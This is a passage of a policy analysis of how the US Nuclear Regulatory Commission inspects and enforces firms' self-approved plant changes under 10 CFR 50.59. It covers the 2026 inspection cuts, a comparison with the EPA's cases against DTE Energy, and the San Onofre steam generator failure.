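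Whether this finds more errors depends on where the errors are. Suppose again that 29 of the 2,880 determinations are wrong. In one case, 3 of the errors are in evaluations and 26 in screenings. In the other, all 29 are in screenings. The chance of reading at least one wrong determination would be:

| How the inspector picks 18 | 3 evaluations and 26 screenings wrong | 29 screenings wrong |
|---|---|---|
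| At random from all 2,880 | 17% | 17% |
| 6 evaluations and 12 screenings | 55% | 12% |
| 18 evaluations | 95% | 0% |

Reading only evaluations is the best choice if firms find the eight criteria hard to apply, but it is useless if their mistake is wrongly screening changes out. The mixture of evaluations and screenings that the NRC long favoured is a reasonable hedge. Inspectors can do better than the table suggests if they also choose well among the screenings, for instance by reading the one for a new safety valve setting rather than the one for a new cabinet label.

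In the team inspection, inspectors can use the plant's risk model to help choose what to sample. One measure is the factor by which the predicted frequency of core damage rises if a given component is assumed to fail. The NRC tells inspectors to give priority to components with a factor of at least 1.3.

A sample chosen by risk, however, is a poor guide to the firm's overall error rate. In the first case above, an inspector reading 6 evaluations and 12 screenings would on average find 0.7 errors in 18, or 4 per cent, which is four times the true rate. Weighting the two groups could correct for this, but only if the inspector had chosen at random within each. When an inspector picks the changes that look most worrying, nobody knows how likely any other change was to be picked, so the weights cannot be calculated. The bias could also go the other way. If a firm takes most care over its biggest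 changes, a sample of those would make the firm look better than it is.

Inspectors lose little at a single site by not sampling at random, because a random sample of 18 determinations wouldn't measure the error rate well either. Even if all 18 were right, the true error rate could be as high as 15 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence, which would mean some 440 wrong determinations. An inspector with time for only 18 should therefore look for the most dangerous mistakes.

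Under the procedures the NRC has used since 2006, inspectors choose all their samples by judgement, so despite thousands of samples, the agency has no sound estimate of how often firms misapply the rule. Adding a few random picks could have helped it estimate the error rate across the industry. If inspectors had drawn 5 screenings at random at each of about 55 sites and found no errors among the 275, the agency could have been fairly confident that firms get fewer than about 1.1 per cent of screenings wrong. That would take perhaps 25 hours a site every three years.

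### Fewer required readings

In 2023 the NRC began a new four-year cycle of engineering inspections, in which each site received one large team inspection and three smaller ones on particular topics. Under the July 2025 version of the procedure, the large inspection took six people about 420 hours and covered components, modifications and lessons from events at other plants, as well as 50.59 determinations. Inspectors sampled between 7 and 19 of these determinations. A two-reactor site makes about 3,840 in four years, so the minimum sample is just under 0.2 per cent of them. Inspectors who looked at a modification also had to check that the firm had applied 50.59 to it correctly, which added a few more determinations to those reviewed.

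On July 1, 2026, the NRC replaced all of these with a single inspection every three years, set out in its *Engineering Safety Performance Inspection* (2026). Two or three inspectors spend about two weeks on it, totaling 175 to 210 hours. Each site must receive at least one "sample", which here means the whole inspection, and no part of it has to concern 50.59. A manager in the regional office decides which of the older procedures the team will draw on, and tells the plant at least 90 days in advance.

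The NRC allows five hours for reading one 50.59 screening or evaluation. Of its five example plans for a 175-hour inspection, three include one such reading and two include none. If 1 per cent of determinations were wrong, reading one at random every three years would have a 1 per cent chance of catching an error each time. The examples are not binding, and most include modifications or fire protection changes, where inspectors may come across a 50.59 decision anyway. A manager worried about a plant could also devote the whole inspection to 50.59, which would allow 35 to 42 readings, about as many as the old maximum. But managers are not required to do this, and they would first need some reason to be worried.

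The new procedure may help inspectors find changes that skipped the 50.59 process. Inspectors used to pick from the firm's list of determinations, which would not include a change that nobody at the plant thought to put through 50.59. The NRC now suggests that they also request lists of every calculation revised, setpoint changed and modification made in the past four years, which they could compare with the list of determinations. But a team has two weeks to cover all of a plant's engineering and may not have time for this comparison.

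### The case for cutting inspection

The new inspection is part of a larger reduction in the baseline programme, the set of routine inspections that every plant receives. In February, Michael King, the NRC's senior staff official, presented the staff's proposal to the commissioners in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026). It would reduce the programme from 2,018 to 1,245 hours a year per site, or by 38 per cent. The reduction includes changes already made in 2025 and others planned for security inspections. Congress had told the agency in 2024 to make its oversight more efficient, and an executive order in 2025 directed it to reduce unnecessary burdens.

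King's main argument is that plants have become safer while the amount of inspection has hardly changed. He compares the early years of the present oversight system, which began in 2000, with recent ones:

- The yearly number of accident precursors, which are events or equipment faults that bring a plant measurably closer to core damage, has fallen by about 60 per cent over 25 years.
- Scrams, or sudden reactor shutdowns, have run at about half their early rate since 2020, despite a slight recent rise.
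- Inspection findings above the lowest grade of significance have averaged about 70 per cent fewer a year since 2015 than from 2000 to 2014.

Over the same period, routine inspection hours fell by only 7 per cent. King attributes the improvement to better maintenance, extra backup equipment and modifications that made plants less vulnerable to single failures. He acknowledges that part of the fall in serious findings came from a change in how the NRC grades security problems. Some reactors have closed, but the staff found essentially the same trends per reactor.

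The staff also listed the drawbacks. Without large teams studying a plant's design in depth, inspectors may miss some latent problems and be slower to notice early signs of declining performance. Greater freedom in choosing samples could lead the regions to inspect plants inconsistently.

The evidence that plants have improved is good and justifies some reduction in inspection. It is weaker support for cutting the review of 50.59 decisions in particular. Scrams and precursors are events that have occurred, whereas a wrong determination may leave a safety system slightly too weak for an accident that never comes. Twenty years without such an accident would look the same whether or not the system was adequate. All of the improvement also came under the heavier inspection programme, so the figures can't show how plants will perform with less inspection.

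### Reservations about the cuts

Commissioner Matthew Marzano approved most of the staff's plan but made a similar point. In *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014* (2026), he argued that engineering inspections mostly produce findings of very low significance because inspectors look for equipment that is close to failing but has not yet failed, so judging the inspections by the seriousness of their findings undervalues them. He considered a yearly visit by regional engineering experts one of the main safeguards in the plan.

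A second commissioner, Bradley Crowell, also approved the engineering proposals on the understanding that inspections would be yearly. In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, he opposed any further reduction until the NRC had reviewed how well the new inspection worked. He noted that the new inspection was already replacing the 2023 system before anyone had properly assessed the older one. He also called the staff's comparison of inspection hours somewhat misleading, because hours had peaked near 2,400 a year between 2007 and 2012 and had already fallen about 16 per cent from that peak, compared with the staff's 7 per cent. He recalled that investigators of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident had concluded that the NRC was too preoccupied with licensing new plants to pay enough attention to those already running.

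The staff had proposed reducing engineering inspection from an average of 280 hours a year to 175. On March 25, the commission told them to carry out the 175-hour inspection every three years instead of annually (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). This matters a great deal for 50.59, because the new inspection, spread over three years, comes to between 58 and 70 hours a year, a quarter of the old amount or less.

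The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* still gives the overall reduction as 38 per cent, although King's figure was based on yearly engineering inspections. Holding them every three years would by itself raise the reduction to about 44 per cent. The commissioners also kept a team inspection of plants' corrective action programmes that the staff had wanted to drop, which restores some of the hours.

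In an NRC press release, Chairman Ho Nieh defended the changes as bringing oversight to the right size for an industry with a strong safety record, and said the agency would keep refining it. The commission told staff they could increase inspection again if safety performance declined significantly. It also ordered a review of the new engineering inspection after 24 months, when about a third of sites will not yet have had their first such inspection. The NRC will also find it harder to compare the results with earlier years, because the commission raised the threshold for recording minor findings at the same time.

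Critics outside the agency have mostly worried about the combined effect of its reforms. The Californian television station KEYT reported experts' concerns that staff cuts and executive orders were eroding the NRC's independence, which former NRC chair Allison Macfarlane described as a matter of national security. In a letter to Nieh published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) in September, senators supported making regulation more efficient but doubted whether the NRC had adequately evaluated the cumulative effects of 27 rulemakings, a new inspection programme and a reorganisation. Neither source discusses 50.59 samples specifically, but the senators' concern clearly applies to the rule, because the NRC also proposes to let firms decide more under it.

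### More decisions for firms to make alone

The July 2026 proposal described earlier would loosen three of the eight criteria, through risk models and approved programmes for changing calculation methods. The other five would stay the same, and firms could keep using the present tests. The NRC would have to approve a programme separately for each calculation method, because it thinks no generic process could suit them all.

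In 1999 the NRC refused to let firms use risk models for this purpose, though it thought it might one day allow them. It also wanted to give firms only a little freedom to adopt methods that gave more favourable results. It now argues that risk models have matured and that better computing has made many of the old methods needlessly crude.

Inspection could become easier or harder. A numerical limit on added risk is easier to check than an engineer's opinion that an increase is "minimal", and the NRC would already have accepted the model. But the inspector would still have to find out whether the firm had represented the change correctly in the model, and five hours may not be enough for that. Firms would also use 50.59 for some changes that they now submit as amendments, which NRC specialists review before the change takes effect. Crowell warned in his vote that the coming rule changes might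 make inspectors' reviews of plant modifications even more essential.

The proposal was still pending in late October 2026, when the NRC completed a separate rule on the use of test data from government demonstration reactors. That rule took from April 2 to October 22, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), a news site's copy of an agency press release. At the same pace, the July package would be finished in the second half of January 2027, a few weeks after its planned publication date of December 29. It could well take longer, since it is 553 pages long, according to Power Magazine. Firms must apply the current eight criteria until a final rule takes effect.

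## What happens when the regulator later disagrees

When inspectors object to a firm's change, they first have to work out whether the firm made no determination about it, documented its determination poorly, or reached the wrong answer. All three break 10 CFR 50.59, but they need different remedies, and some are much easier to prove than others.

A plant might replace a cooling pump with a model that starts more slowly. If the maintenance crew treats this as a routine swap and nobody applies 50.59, the firm has made no determination. The new pump may still be acceptable, and the firm can find out by doing the analysis late. If an engineer applies the rule but writes only "no adverse effect", an inspector can object to the missing reasoning without knowing much about pumps. If the engineer explains at length why the slower start barely matters, but is mistaken, the inspector has to show why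 the engineering argument is wrong.

The NRC does not always distinguish poor documentation from a wrong conclusion. For example, it faulted San Onofre for an inadequate written evaluation, although the engineers' actual mistake was misclassifying a new computer code.

### The NRC's two enforcement paths

NRC staff call their system for handling 50.59 violations the "dual path", according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General. One path is part of the Reactor Oversight Process, the agency's system for rating operating plants. Staff estimate how much a problem affected safety and give it a colour, from green for very low significance through white and yellow to red.

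The other path, traditional enforcement, is for violations that impede the NRC's work. The Inspector General's examples are failing to carry out a 50.59 analysis, failing to get prior approval for a change, failing to notify the NRC of a change, and giving the agency incomplete or inaccurate information.

The NRC needs the second path because a firm can break the rule without making the plant less safe. If the slow pump turns out to be harmless, the NRC has little to grade on the safety path, but the firm still denied the regulator its review. In a vote the NRC published, one commissioner agreed with keeping both paths for violations that are wilful, affect the agency's ability to oversee plants, or have actual or potential consequences.

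Traditional enforcement has four severity levels, from I for the most significant violations to IV for the least. *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that the NRC generally treats level IV violations as "non-cited", meaning it records them without sending a formal notice of violation. For more serious cases, it can issue a notice, impose a fine, bar individuals from the industry, or modify, suspend or revoke a licence. It took 71 of these escalated actions in 2025 and 73 in 2024, against companies and individuals across all the activities it regulates.

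Errors under 50.59 seldom lead to a fine. All 94 findings from the inspections of 2013 to 2017 were in the lowest recorded grade, which does not normally result in one. San Onofre's violation was classed as minor, a category below that grade.

The grades may also have been inconsistent. In 2016 several NRC staff told the Inspector General's auditors that the agency had not made clear when a 50.59 finding was more than minor, or how to decide its severity. Other staff were already working on clearer guidance, but they had not involved the branch in charge of 50.59, which did not know that inspectors were having trouble.

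### A change that is already in the plant

The firm must correct a violation whatever its grade. King said so explicitly in February 2026, when he proposed recording fewer minor findings. If nobody made a determination, the firm has to make one, and if the record is poor, it has to write a better one. If the determination was wrong, the firm can apply for an amendment, alter the change so that it no longer needs one, or remove the change, much as it could have chosen to do beforehand.

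These choices are harder after installation. A plant can put the old pump back in a few days, but removing a component the size of a house may cost more than the original project. If the plant applies late, a refusal would mean shutting down or rebuilding something that appears to work, so the NRC is probably a little more likely to approve the change than it would have been in advance.

The firm can also dispute the violation. The NRC's *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026) lists new guidance on disputed violations among the July revisions, intended to make the agency's responses efficient and proportionate. King notes that the NRC can escalate even a minor violation if the firm leaves it uncorrected.

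Sometimes the agency decides in advance not to pursue a whole class of violations. Since August 2025, the NRC's *Enforcement Policy* has included an interim policy of enforcement discretion for some firms that store spent fuel in casks. It applies when they adopt design changes that the cask's certificate holder made under 10 CFR 72.48, the parallel rule for storage.

### A higher threshold for recording findings

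Until 2026, inspectors used a list of questions and examples to decide whether a problem was more than minor and so belonged in a public inspection report. King's staff reviewed past green findings and thought the questions were too subjective. Regional offices had differed widely in how many green findings they recorded, and the gap peaked in 2013. The NRC narrowed the gap with guidance and training in 2015, but it gave the training only once, and many inspectors have since left.

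Herrera's memo of March 25 records the commission's approval of a new test. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) described the resulting updates to the inspection manual in June. Under the staff's proposal, a problem is more than minor only if it had some actual impact:

- Equipment that controls an accident or holds in radioactive material must have been inoperable or unavailable. An error in a design or calculation also counts if it removes the grounds for presuming that the equipment would work.
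- A problem that caused an unplanned shutdown counts, but one that might make the plant less reliable in future does not.
- A loss of safety margin is minor if the equipment remains operable.

The last point matters most for 50.59. In the earlier containment example, a firm needed an amendment to adopt a calculation that lowered the predicted peak pressure from 50 units to 45. If it adopts the calculation without an amendment, it has misapplied the eighth criterion, but the building is as strong as before, so the problem would be minor under the new test. The NRC could in principle still use traditional enforcement because the firm denied it a review, but inspectors would have to consider that serious enough to write up.

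The staff had considered options ranging from no change to abolishing green findings. They expected the new test to be easier to apply and to leave more time for serious problems. They also expected fewer green findings in public reports, which might reduce outsiders' confidence in the inspections and make it harder to spot a common weakness behind several small findings. A staff member formally objected to the new test, but the NRC has kept the objection and its reply confidential.

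More consistent grading is useful, and firms must still fix minor violations. But many of the errors that 50.59 is meant to prevent reduce a safety margin without disabling anything. A firm could now repeatedly misjudge small changes for years, and little of this would appear in the public record.

### How far a regulator may second-guess a forecast

In a 50.59 evaluation, the firm has to predict, among other things, whether a change will make an accident or malfunction more likely. In its inspection manual, the NRC instructs inspectors to understand why it licensed the plant, so that they can review the firm's evaluation independently.

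Air pollution law has a similar system, and judges have disagreed about whether the regulator should go that far. New Source Review, a programme Congress created in 1977, requires a permit for a new factory or power plant that could emit large amounts of pollution. Existing plants are exempt until they undergo a "major modification", meaning a change that significantly increases emissions. The operator forecasts whether its project will cause such an increase, and doesn't need the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to approve the forecast.

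For an existing unit, the operator starts with the highest annual emissions it expects in the years after the project, usually five. It then subtracts recent actual emissions, called the baseline, and any increase that is unrelated to the project and that the unit could have accommodated before it. Growing demand for electricity is the most common reason for such an increase, so lawyers call this second subtraction the demand growth exclusion. For sulphur dioxide or nitrogen oxides, a remaining increase of 40 tons a year or more is significant.

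#### The overhaul at Monroe

In March 2010 the power company DTE Energy began a $65 million overhaul of a coal-fired unit in Monroe, Michigan. About 600 workers spent some 83 days on it. The company forecast that sulphur dioxide emissions would rise by 3,701 tons a year and nitrogen oxides by 4,096 tons, roughly a hundred times the threshold. It then attributed all the increase to demand growth, which left a projected increase of zero.

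DTE sent these figures to Michigan's environmental agency the day before work began. The state took no action. The EPA learned of the project two months later and soon sued, arguing that DTE should have obtained a permit. A permit would have required modern pollution controls. The EPA's expert estimated that these would cut the unit's sulphur dioxide by at least 95 per cent and its nitrogen oxides by at least 90 per cent. DTE put the cost of such controls for Monroe at $1.7 billion.

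The size of the forecast increase also determines what records an operator has to keep. In *United States v. DTE Energy* (2013), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set out the rule in steps. For a pollutant with a threshold of 40 tons a year, they work as follows:

| Forecast increase | What the operator must do |
|---|---|
| 40 tons or more after the exclusion | Get a permit and install modern controls |
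| 20 to 40 tons after the exclusion | Report the calculation, monitor emissions for at least five years, and report if they exceed the forecast |
| Under 20 tons after the exclusion, but 20 or more before it | Keep a record of the calculation |
| Under 20 tons even before the exclusion | Nothing |

The EPA adopted these steps in 2007 because another appeals court had asked how it would catch operators who wrongly decided they had nothing to record. The agency had replied that it could always inspect plants and demand information, but the judges observed that "even inherent authority depends on evidence".

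The rule still has a weakness, because an operator that relies more on its own judgement about the exclusion can have a lighter duty. In the Monroe project, DTE excluded thousands of tons, which put it in the third row, where an operator only has to keep a record. An operator that forecast an increase of 25 tons and excluded nothing would have had to report it and monitor emissions for years.

#### Where the judges divided

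The trial judge ruled that the EPA could not sue until measurements showed that emissions had risen. The Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling 2–1 in 2013. Judge Rogers wrote that the EPA could act if an operator made no forecast, used the wrong baseline period, or wrongly took the threshold to be 400 tons. But he warned that letting the agency second-guess forecasts would turn a "project-and-report scheme" into one of prior approval. Judge Batchelder dissented, reasoning that there had been no major modification because emissions had not risen.

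The trial judge then ruled for DTE again, concluding that the EPA could make only a "surface review" of the forecast. In *United States v. DTE Energy* (2017), the same three appeal judges reversed that decision too, but each wrote a separate opinion.

Judge Daughtrey held that the EPA could examine the facts behind the exclusion. DTE had subtracted the whole increase but given the agency little more than its totals, with no evidence that demand was the cause. There was also good reason to think the project was the cause. The unit already ran whenever it could, but outages kept it idle almost 20 per cent of the time, and the overhaul would make it more reliable and let it run for at least 12 more days a year.

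Rogers, who had written the 2013 opinion, now dissented. In his view, DTE had considered the relevant information, applied the exclusion and given an explanation, and no regulation said how detailed the explanation had to be. He thought the EPA had merely interpreted the same information differently. If DTE had to prove its interpretation was the more reasonable one, he argued, a court would need to hold a trial before construction could start, which would amount to prior approval.

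Batchelder largely agreed with Rogers about how the system ought to work, but she considered herself bound by the 2013 decision. In that decision, the court had sent the case back even though, in her view, the EPA was alleging only a technical error. She therefore voted with Daughtrey to reverse. A lawyer writing for the American College of Environmental Lawyers remarked that it was odd for the government to win when only one of the three judges agreed with its position.

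The judges disagreed partly about what DTE had done wrong. Daughtrey thought DTE had documented its decision badly and had probably reached the wrong answer. Rogers found the documentation adequate and thought the answer was up to the company. The case established that the EPA can challenge a forecast before emissions rise, but it did not settle how much explanation an operator must give.

In 2017, all three judges accepted that, under the earlier decision, later measurements could not excuse a forecast that broke the rules. Actual emissions from the unit were below the baseline in 2011 and 2012, but this does not vindicate DTE's forecast. The company had justified the exclusion by predicting that demand would rise, and emissions stayed low because demand fell.

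I think Daughtrey has the better argument about explanations on the record the court described, because a reviewer who is given only the company's total cannot tell a considered exclusion from an invented one. Rogers's worry about prior approval is reasonable, but the NRC's experience suggests that reviewing the substance of firms' decisions need not lead to it. Its inspectors have done so for many years without turning 50.59 into a system of prior approval, because they read only a few decisions and firms don't have to wait for them.

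#### The EPA's retreat from its own victory

The EPA soon decided not to use the power it had won. Scott Pruitt, then the agency's head, told its regional offices in *New Source Review Preconstruction Permitting Requirements* (2017) that the EPA would not second-guess a forecast if the operator had followed the prescribed calculation, record-keeping and notification rules. He made an exception for clear errors, such as using the wrong threshold. The agency would also not start a new case of this kind unless measurements showed that emissions had risen significantly. Four days later, the Supreme Court declined to hear DTE's appeal, according to the National Law Review.

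The policy has since changed with the presidency. In *New Source Review Preconstruction Permitting Requirements*, Regan (2022) withdrew the memo in two short paragraphs. In *EPA Policy on Enforceability and Use of the Actual-to-Projected-Actual Applicability Test*, Zeldin (2025) reinstated it in September 2025, objecting that Regan had neither given reasons nor replaced it. On a web page updated in March 2026, the EPA still promises not to second-guess forecasts. In May, the EPA (2026) proposed to revise the permit rules again, but the proposal concerns what counts as beginning construction.

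In a later case against DTE and its subsidiaries, emissions did rise. EES Coke Battery makes coke for steelmaking on Zug Island, near Detroit. In 2014 it asked Michigan to remove a limit on burning one of its waste gases as fuel. It concluded from its own analysis that this was not a major modification, and the state issued the permit. Planet Detroit (2025) reported that a federal judge found the plant's sulphur dioxide emissions had later exceeded both the baseline and the company's forecast by at least 40 tons, and that the company had failed to meet its reporting duties in 2018 and 2019.

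In *United States v. EES Coke Battery* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan ordered the companies to pay a penalty of $100,000,001, apply for the permits they should have had, and provide $20 million for local air quality projects. The Justice Department says $100 million of the penalty was for the main claim, which leaves one dollar for the failure to report. The judgment came more than eleven years after the state issued the permit.

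#### Reviewing the procedure or the answer

In a procedural review, the regulator checks whether the firm took the required steps and kept the required records. In a substantive review, it also checks whether the firm's answer was right. The EPA now limits itself mostly to procedure before a project and relies on measured emissions afterwards, whereas NRC inspectors examine the substance of the few determinations they read.

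The EPA can defend its approach because a plant's emissions can be measured every year, which should eventually reveal a bad forecast. But the record-keeping rule does not require an operator in DTE's position to monitor emissions after the project. The operator could also attribute a measured increase to demand, and the EPA argued in court that if it had to defer to the operator's forecast, it would have to defer to that explanation too.

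Waiting for results would be a poor policy for nuclear plants, because an accident may be the first sign that a determination was wrong. Unless a regulator concerned with rare disasters examines the reasoning in at least some determinations, it will hardly ever find errors in those that are well documented.

### When a penalty deters

A firm that cared only about money would compare what it gains from a breach with what it expects to lose. If *p* is the chance of detection, *F* the penalty and *G* the gain, the penalty deters when:

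*p* × *F* > *G*

Suppose that a plant can save $500,000 by skipping an amendment that it knows it needs. If the chance of detection is 5 per cent, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of only $50,000. The fine would have to exceed $10 million to deter the firm. The required amount depends heavily on the chance of detection:

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed to offset a $500,000 gain |
|---|---|
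| 0.625% | $80 million |
| 5% | $10 million |
| 20% | $2.5 million |
| 50% | $1 million |

The first row is the chance that a random sample of 18 would include a particular determination at a two-reactor site. The real chance is probably higher, because inspectors choose better than at random and an employee may report the breach. But it would have to be far higher for ordinary fines to work alone.

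In the EES Coke judgment, the court found that the companies had saved about $70 million by not complying. A $100 million penalty outweighs that saving only if the chance of having to pay it is above 70 per cent. Planet Detroit reported that the judge put the gain between $46.4 million and $99.1 million, so the chance needed could be anywhere from 46 to 99 per cent. A company that expected a good chance of escaping such a penalty might still have gained, on average, by not complying.

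A non-cited violation can still deter some firms, even though the fine is zero. The same arithmetic implies that it deters nobody, but the condition leaves out several other consequences for the firm.

Reversing the change is often the firm's largest cost when the regulator disagrees. If the plant in the example would have to spend $15 million on repairs and replacement power, a 5 per cent chance of detection gives an expected cost of $750,000. Even without a fine, this exceeds the $500,000 gain. The threat of reversal is weaker when the change is a new calculation, which the firm can withdraw cheaply, or a component so expensive to take out that the regulator may hesitate to insist on removal.

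A firm may also lose some of its freedom to approve its own changes. The NRC can modify a licence, so it could presumably make a firm seek approval for changes that other firms make alone. Firms make about 480 determinations a year for each reactor, so the delays could cost far more than most fines. However, the regulator would have to be willing to use this power and to review the extra applications.

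Damage to a firm's reputation is harder to measure. A published finding may worry investors and neighbours, and it gives inspectors a reason to look more closely next time. Such damage is one of the few consequences of a low-grade violation, and the NRC reduced it in 2026 by deciding to publish fewer of these violations.

Honest error is a more basic problem for the condition, because an engineer who sincerely believes that a change needs no amendment isn't weighing a gain against a penalty. A penalty can still make the firm more careful, for instance by giving it a reason to get a second opinion. But if the penalty were large enough, firms would apply for amendments they don't need, which would defeat the purpose of letting them decide.

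Courts and regulators tend to treat honest mistakes more leniently. The judge in the EES Coke case reduced the penalty by $5 million because the companies "earnestly believed" that their permit allowed the extra emissions, Planet Detroit reported, although they had not cut emissions after the EPA's notice of violation. The reduction was less than 5 per cent.

The NRC has another reason for leniency. Morgan Lewis notes that the agency uses enforcement both to deter violations and to encourage firms to find and correct their own. Because inspectors read so few determinations, a firm's own engineers are by far the most likely people to discover a mistake in an old one. They will have less reason to look if reporting it brings a large fine.

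## San Onofre: a self-approved change that closed a nuclear plant

In 2010 and 2011, Southern California Edison restarted the two working reactors at San Onofre with new steam generators whose design the NRC had not approved in advance. One generator leaked within a year, and neither reactor has run since January 2012. Edison had written up its reasons for not seeking approval, and NRC inspectors had reviewed that write-up as part of a sample and found nothing wrong with it.

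### The new generators

A steam generator is a large heat exchanger. Hot, radioactive water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin U-shaped tubes, and clean water around the tubes boils into steam for the turbine. The tube walls keep the two apart. Each San Onofre reactor had two generators, each about 20 metres tall. The originals were wearing out years before the plant's licences ended in 2022, so Edison hired Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in September 2004 to build four new ones. The overhaul cost $670 million, according to KPBS's *Inspector Faults Regulator On San Onofre Nuclear Plant Review*.

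Replacing steam generators without an amendment was normal. Between 1989 and 2014, 53 of the 65 American plants with steam generators did so under 50.59, and 6 did so after an amendment, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General. But Edison's new generators were not copies of the old ones. An NRC team that investigated the leak described the differences in NRC's *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2012):

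| | Original | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Tubes in each generator | 9,350 | 9,727 |
| Tube metal | Alloy 600 | Alloy 690 |
| Tube wall | 0.048 inches | 0.043 inches |
| Central support | A cylinder under the plate that holds the tube ends | None, but a thicker plate |
| Support for the bends in the tubes | Diagonal bars and vertical straps | V-shaped bars resting on the tubes |

Most of these changes addressed known faults. Alloy 690 resists cracking better, but it conducts heat less well, so the generators needed more tube surface. In the old design, water rushing around the central cylinder had worn the tubes there, so Mitsubishi removed the cylinder and used the space for tubes.

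### Edison's determination

Edison needed amendments for two changes to its technical specifications, one on tube inspection and repair and the other on the peak pressure in the containment building after an accident. It applied in June 2008, and the NRC approved the amendments a year later. Edison handled everything else under 50.59.

Edison's screening found that three changes needed a full evaluation, all of them to methods of calculation. One was the switch of computer codes that the NRC later criticised, and another replaced a computer program with a hand calculation. Because all three concerned methods, Edison marked the first seven criteria "not applicable". It answered "no" to the eighth and concluded that it needed no licence amendment. The screening had effectively excluded the physical redesign, including the new tube supports, from the full evaluation, so Edison never tested it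 against the criteria on accidents and malfunctions.

### The 2009 inspection

Three inspectors from the NRC's regional office visited the plant from August 24 to September 4, 2009, just before installation began. They sampled 35 items: 8 evaluations, 15 changes that Edison had screened out, and 12 plant modifications. The eight evaluations included the one for Unit 2's steam generators.

The Inspector General later interviewed the team. Two of the three had qualified as inspectors about 14 months earlier, and the third was still in training. The inspector assigned to the steam generators was doing roughly his second 50.59 inspection, and the NRC had no formal course on the subject. He spent two or three days on the file, with some help from the others. He recalled reading the screening line by line and asking Edison's engineers about their claim that the old and new computer codes gave results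 within 1 per cent of each other. Nobody on the team was an expert in either code.

They reported no significant findings after those few days of reading. In March 2010, the NRC concluded in another report, based partly on their work, that the design and planning of the replacement raised no significant issues either.

Other inspectors caught a simpler problem at the plant that August. Edison had removed a flood seal from an emergency pump room in 2005 and left the change out of two updates to its safety analysis report. The NRC (2012) later sent Senator Barbara Boxer an inspection report that included the violation. An inspector can find a missing seal by comparing a room with its description, but a wrong number in a manufacturer's computer model is much harder to find.

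### The leak and the closure

Unit 2 returned to power in April 2010 and Unit 3 in February 2011. At 3:05 p.m. on January 31, 2012, a radiation alarm alerted operators to a leak in one of Unit 3's steam generators. The generator was leaking about 75 gallons a day, half of what the licence allowed, but the rate was rising quickly. The operators shut the reactor down within two and a half hours. Edison estimated that a member of the public could have received 0.0000452 millirem of radiation, less than a two-millionth of the annual limit.

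The damage inside was much more serious than the release. More than 100 tubes in Unit 3 had worn by rubbing against each other. Edison pressure-tested 129 tubes and eight failed, so they might have broken in some accidents. Unit 2, already shut for refuelling, had two tubes with shallow wear of the same kind.

The NRC sent a special inspection team in March and got Edison to commit to dealing with the damage before restarting either reactor. In October, Edison proposed running Unit 2 at no more than 70 per cent power for up to 150 days before inspecting the tubes again. The environmental group Friends of the Earth had argued that the NRC's restart process amounted to a license amendment, which would give the public a right to request a hearing. An NRC licensing board agreed on May 13, 2013. On June 7, Edison announced that it would retire both reactors. It gave no reason in its formal letter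 to the NRC. The commissioners later vacated the board's ruling as moot.

### The design error

When steam and water flow past a tube fast enough, they can feed its vibration until it swings violently, an effect called fluid-elastic instability. Engineers measure the danger with a stability ratio:

stability ratio = flow speed ÷ critical speed

The ratio must stay below 1. Mitsubishi calculated that it would not exceed 0.5 at San Onofre, which looked like a comfortable margin.

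But Mitsubishi's computer code had badly underestimated the flow speed. For one tube that several models covered, the code gave 2.5 metres per second. The special inspection team's own model gave 5.2, and Mitsubishi got 5.6 when it reran the case with the same independent software the team had used. Across the generator, Mitsubishi's new speeds were about three times those used in the design. If the critical speed stays the same, doubling the flow speed raises the ratio of the two from, say, 0.5 to 1, which uses up the whole margin.

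Mitsubishi said it had built in some caution by multiplying its calculated speeds by 1.5, but the NRC team found that the code needed this multiplier just to match test results. Mitsubishi had also not tested a mock-up of the San Onofre design.

The direction of the vibration made the error harder to foresee. Designers usually guarded against tubes vibrating out of the plane of their U-shape, and assumed that this protection would also stop them from vibrating within the plane. The tubes at San Onofre vibrated within the plane, the first known case in any nuclear steam generator, according to Dapas and colleagues.

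In December 2013 the NRC found that Edison had broken its design-control rules by failing to verify the flow and vibration design. It graded the violation white, or low to moderate significance, for Unit 3. It graded the same failure green for Unit 2, because that unit's tubes had not leaked. The NRC dated the failures to January and April 2008, more than a year before its inspectors read the 50.59 file.

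### The Inspector General against the NRC staff

The Inspector General concluded in October 2014 that the NRC had missed an opportunity in 2009. NRC specialists who read the file after the shutdown found conclusions that lacked enough support, and the screening had omitted at least 14 changed methods. The Inspector General wrote that without knowing how Edison would have screened those methods, there was "no assurance" that the inspectors had been right to accept that Edison needed no amendment. The acting head of the NRC's reactor office also said he could not tell whether Edison had needed an amendment.

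Two former regional officials went further. The former deputy administrator thought the NRC would have rejected the design, though Utility Dive reported only that he believed a review might have uncovered the flaw. Elmo Collins, the former regional administrator, told investigators "We wouldn't approve them", according to KPBS, but he was judging by what was known after the leak.

In March 2015, Dapas and colleagues accepted that the NRC's oversight of 50.59 needed improvement but considered the Inspector General's issues tangential to the design error that caused the leak. They replied that inspectors check only a sample and were never meant to cover every part of a firm's programme. They also stood by the later inspections, which had found that Edison needed no amendment.

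These positions are mostly compatible. The Inspector General asked whether the NRC had good grounds for accepting Edison's determination, and the staff explained why the tubes wore out. The NRC could have had poor grounds for accepting the determination even if it had nothing to do with the leak.

They did disagree about whether Edison had needed an amendment. The Inspector General pointed out that the follow-up inspection had excused Edison's use of a new code because the NRC had approved it at other plants for "similar" applications, but the rule requires approval for the "intended" application.

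Friends of the Earth had asked the NRC to make Edison apply for an amendment. William Dean, the head of the NRC's reactor office, refused in October 2015 because the plant had closed. In *Revised Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206*, he also found that Edison's conclusion that it didn't need an amendment was consistent with the rule. Dean had co-signed the staff's review seven months earlier. His decision records that the NRC's review board thought further work was not warranted to settle conclusively whether the gaps identified by the Inspector General would have required an amendment. His finding therefore shows only that the NRC had found no proof that Edison needed an amendment by the time it stopped looking.

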